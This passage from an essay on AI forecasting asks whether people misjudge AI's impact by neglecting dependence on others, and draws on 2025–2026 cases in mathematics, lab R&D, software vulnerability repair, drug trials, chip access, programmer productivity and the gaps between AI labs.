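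In the 2023 project, the concerned participants spent eight weeks discussing AI with skeptics, who believed that many tasks would go on requiring humans. If the concerned participants had merely overlooked this possibility, their forecasts should have fallen a lot once someone pointed it out. Their median forecast fell only from 25 to 20 percent, which is some evidence that they hadn't merely overlooked it. But people can keep an intuition even after hearing a correct explanation. Most of the students who chose to reorganize the wrong emergency room didn't change their minds after Svenson and his colleagues showed them how to calculate the hours. The skeptics in the 2023 project didn't move much either, although the concerned participants thought the skeptics were underestimating AI.

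Written reasons have a similar weakness, because people can think of them after they have settled on a number. A forecaster who mentions electricity grids may have lowered a forecast because of them, or may have mentioned them to justify a forecast that already felt right. Forecasts can also depend on how finely a question divides the possibilities, as they did for the experts on the Cuban missile crisis. To find out whether ideas about interdependence affect forecasts, researchers would have to change what participants read about it, and none of these studies did.

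Past accuracy doesn't yet show which group is more likely to be right, either. The Forecasting Research Institute looked at 38 questions from an earlier tournament that had answers by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well and that both had underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over a later period superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. These results mainly concern AI's abilities, and people who predict those well may not be as good at predicting how governments and customers will react. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that even people who predicted AI's abilities well have done much worse on politics and culture.

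## What AI changed quickly and slowly in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, a few AI laboratories transformed some fields within months, but in others they had to wait for volunteers, patients or chipmakers. Comparing these fields gives a rough test of Hanson's claim. If people neglect what a group needs from others, they should expect too much of a laboratory mainly where its work depends on many other people and organizations.

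### Proofs that nobody had to wait for

A mathematical proof needs no factory or clinical trial, and a computer can often check it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that AI results had resolved 32 of the top 100 within six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when they never resolved more than four in a year. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models.

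OpenAI released 372 math results on a single day in October. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9 percent of them. It solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Even if every failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the project would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which one large company can easily afford.

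OpenAI supplied 42 percent of the results with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, so checking those results didn't have to wait for referees. Within four days, it had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

The model relied on other people's earlier work. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognized a trick of his own, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Choosing problems also takes work. Thomas Bloom compiled a list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of them so unclear that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version (Quanta Magazine, 2026). But OpenAI didn't need Sauer to cooperate, because he had already published his trick. A forecaster who lists everything a company depends on should also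 ask which of those things it still has to wait for.

The new proofs have so far changed mathematics much more than anything else. When he wrote *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the October results. He expected some to follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers. Understanding them will take mathematicians much longer than three hours per paper.

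### Progress inside the laboratories

AI hadn't sped up every kind of technical work by the summer of 2026. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software flaws, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in the optimization of algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, was still improving by about 50 rating points a year, and nearly all of its improvements came from people.

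One of these slow series sped up almost immediately afterwards. Multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and mathematicians have been trying to lower the exponent ω since 1969. Six improvements after 2010 lowered the record by 0.0024, to about 2.371. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25 (Andreas Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). That drop is about fifty times as large as the previous six combined, so anyone who had extended the trend in August would have badly underestimated it.

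Another caveat in the August comparison was that laboratories might be keeping their efficiency gains secret. Three months later, Pachocki (2026) published some of OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The "loss" measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

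It is less clear why the loss fell so quickly. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, on chips it already had. If gw is right, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up, and the pace may not last. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't cover the later stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. So a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss doesn't mean that AI's abilities are improving seven times as fast.

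Pretraining progress may also depend less on clever algorithms than people assume. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. A company that wants to repeat these gains needs good text as well as good researchers, though it can do much of the selecting and filtering itself.

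At Anthropic, the dispute is about how much of the speedup AI caused. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative before publication. METR estimated that research there had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. He uses a formula in which

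software progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

If AI doubles what researchers get done but they have the same number of computers for experiments, progress becomes only 1.46 times as fast. To double the speed of progress, the company has to double its computing power too. But Tadepalli also argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to buy more computers, so AI could deserve some indirect credit for those purchases.

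Hiring may have helped too. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) notes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as a major factor. An observer who sees only that Anthropic's models are improving faster could easily credit the AI with gains that came from new staff and chips, much as players in the weak-link game credited a speaker with the effect of the group's small size.

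### Software flaws waiting for repair

AI systems have become very good at finding security flaws in software. The August comparison counted how many flaws several organizations had published.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 | June 24 |
| OpenSSL (encrypts data) | 6 | 39 | August 5 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | August 4 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | August 11 |

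Finding a software flaw doesn't make anyone safer until someone fixes it. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets security researchers use its strongest models to look for flaws. By November 2, the project had 37,966 findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while the company had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. The gap between findings and fixes is growing. The security firm VulnCheck calculated in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the project added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2.

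The delays begin at Anthropic. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which staff had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic then offered maintainers a tool to scan their software and sort the findings themselves, which moved some of the checking to people outside the company, many of them volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, received 45 reports and examined 34. He found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

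But Anthropic's ledger makes repairs look slower than they are. VulnCheck's count of published flaws credited to Anthropic had reached 442, more than twice the number the ledger marked as fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) also notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026), more than it published in all of 2025. Microsoft owns its software and pays the people who repair it, so it has less need to wait for anyone else.

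AI could eventually relieve the maintainers by writing the repairs too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models seldom closed every way of exploiting a flaw without changing how the program behaved. The study started in May 2026 with models that companies have since replaced, so newer ones may do better. If they do, a forecaster who treats human repair work as a fixed limit will expect too little change.

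Attackers haven't kept pace with the discoveries either. In the first half of 2026, 45 percent more flaws were published than in the previous six months, but the number known to have been useful to attackers rose by only 10 percent. More attacks may follow, since criminals often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication. Saxe (2026), in *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They're just not evenly distributed*, finds that Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple have so far prevented mass exploitation by spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on security, while other organizations have had mixed results. Someone who predicted a wave of break-ins from the number of flaws alone would overlook how defenders respond.

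### Patients, chips and offices

Insilico Medicine used AI to discover rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and had chosen the compound by early 2021, after about 18 months of work. In September 2026, it gave the drug to the first patient in a large final trial, and the trial's lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, according to Insilico's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). The whole process, from the start of the search to approval, would then take about ten or eleven years. Insilico's AI may already have shortened the first stage considerably, but even an infinitely fast AI could save at most the 18 months that stage took. By the bottleneck formula, this would make the whole process less than 1.2 times as fast.

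The investigator's estimate is a forecast that fully allows for the trial, so rentosertib's slow progress doesn't show that people expect drugs too soon. It would support Hanson's claim only if someone had predicted an earlier approval because they forgot about patients and regulators.

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot depends on chips that it can't freely buy. It has used advanced American chips in overseas data centers, and in November 2026 the US government began requiring licenses for many such arrangements. According to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. A company hoping for looser rules might exaggerate the harm, but this forecast suggests that Moonshot's staff don't see their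 company as self-sufficient.

Businesses adopted AI quickly, but most saw little effect from it at first. Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. About 70 percent of firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three. The survey came out in February 2026, before the year's strongest models, so its results may already be out of date. The findings partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that organizations would need a long time to change how they work.

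### Programmers who expected to save time

METR ran one of the few experiments that compared people's expectations of AI with a measured result. In early 2025, it had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards, they still thought AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

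In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. They also probably understated the time saved, because many programmers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thought AI was probably helping programmers more than it had a year earlier, but had to redesign the experiment to find out how much.

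The 2025 trial is good evidence that people can misjudge the speed of their own work. It's weaker evidence about interdependence, because each programmer worked mostly alone, with a tool that was less useful than it seemed. It's also a reason to be cautious about the Anthropic researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them, although they use far better models.

### Forecasts and outcomes

People have often underestimated AI on problems with clear answers. In July 2025, several AI systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, enough for a gold medal. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected this so soon. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster expected a gold medal in 2035 and the median AI expert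 in 2030.

Even forecasters who accepted exponential growth could underestimate its rate. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long people need to do them. It first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. A later update found a doubling time of about three and a half months for more recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Over two years, someone using the old rate would expect 11-fold growth instead of 100-fold. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a programming test in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

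Some forecasts were far too high. According to the August comparison, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted in August 2026 that people would have solutions to about 99 percent of current mathematical questions by the end of the year. In early December, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems as solved in the previous six months. AI needs very little from others to do mathematics, so neglect of interdependence can't easily explain Naskręcki's overestimate. He seems to have extrapolated too far from a few extraordinary months.

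*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, also looks too fast by one measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared it with figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks their models can complete in real research work. The scenario's tasks were more than 110 times as long as those the models completed 80 percent of the time. Task lengths estimated from METR's tests were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

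Part of that gap may come from comparing different kinds of work. METR's tests have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, while a task inside a company may have vague goals and involve code that other people keep changing. A forecast of test results could be right even if AI does much worse at the company's work. The mistake would be assuming that AI will do equally well at both, and a person might make it either because they forgot that colleagues affect the work or because they overestimated the AI.

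These examples can't show how often people make each error. Journalists and researchers pick cases because the results are surprising, so accurate forecasts rarely get as much attention. The cases also cover only two years, in which one technology improved unusually fast. Most of them also lack an earlier forecast to compare with the result. Nobody seems to have asked people in 2025 how quickly volunteers would repair thousands of AI-found flaws, so we can't tell from the backlog whether they would have guessed wrong.

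### Whether the leaders pull away

If one laboratory were outgrowing the rest, its rivals should be falling further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) compared the best downloadable models with the best models that companies sell access to. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was about six months behind. These gaps are short, and Moonshot has one of the shortest despite its limited access to chips.

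If AI progress speeds up, a constant gap in months can mean a growing gap in ability. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every seven months, a rival three months behind can do tasks about 74 percent as long as the leader's. If it doubles every three and a half months, the rival can do tasks only about 55 percent as long. Followers would then have to shorten their delay to keep the same relative ability, and the new limits on chips may make that harder for Moonshot.

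The lead has also shifted between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist compared how fast each company's models have improved on a combined index of tests. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and its models moved ahead. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and it caught up. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was benefiting from the same kind of training a year later. This would fit Hanson's view that rivals eventually copy an important advance. But if AI progress is accelerating, the leader might do a lot with a year's advantage.

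All these comparisons use models that the public can test. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with models that Anthropic hadn't released, and Cotra and colleagues' chart of OpenAI's loss also includes an internal model. If the leading companies hold back their best systems for longer than their rivals do, the true gap is larger than Raschka's figures suggest. An outsider who judges a company only by its products could then underestimate what it can do, even while correctly counting everyone it depends on.
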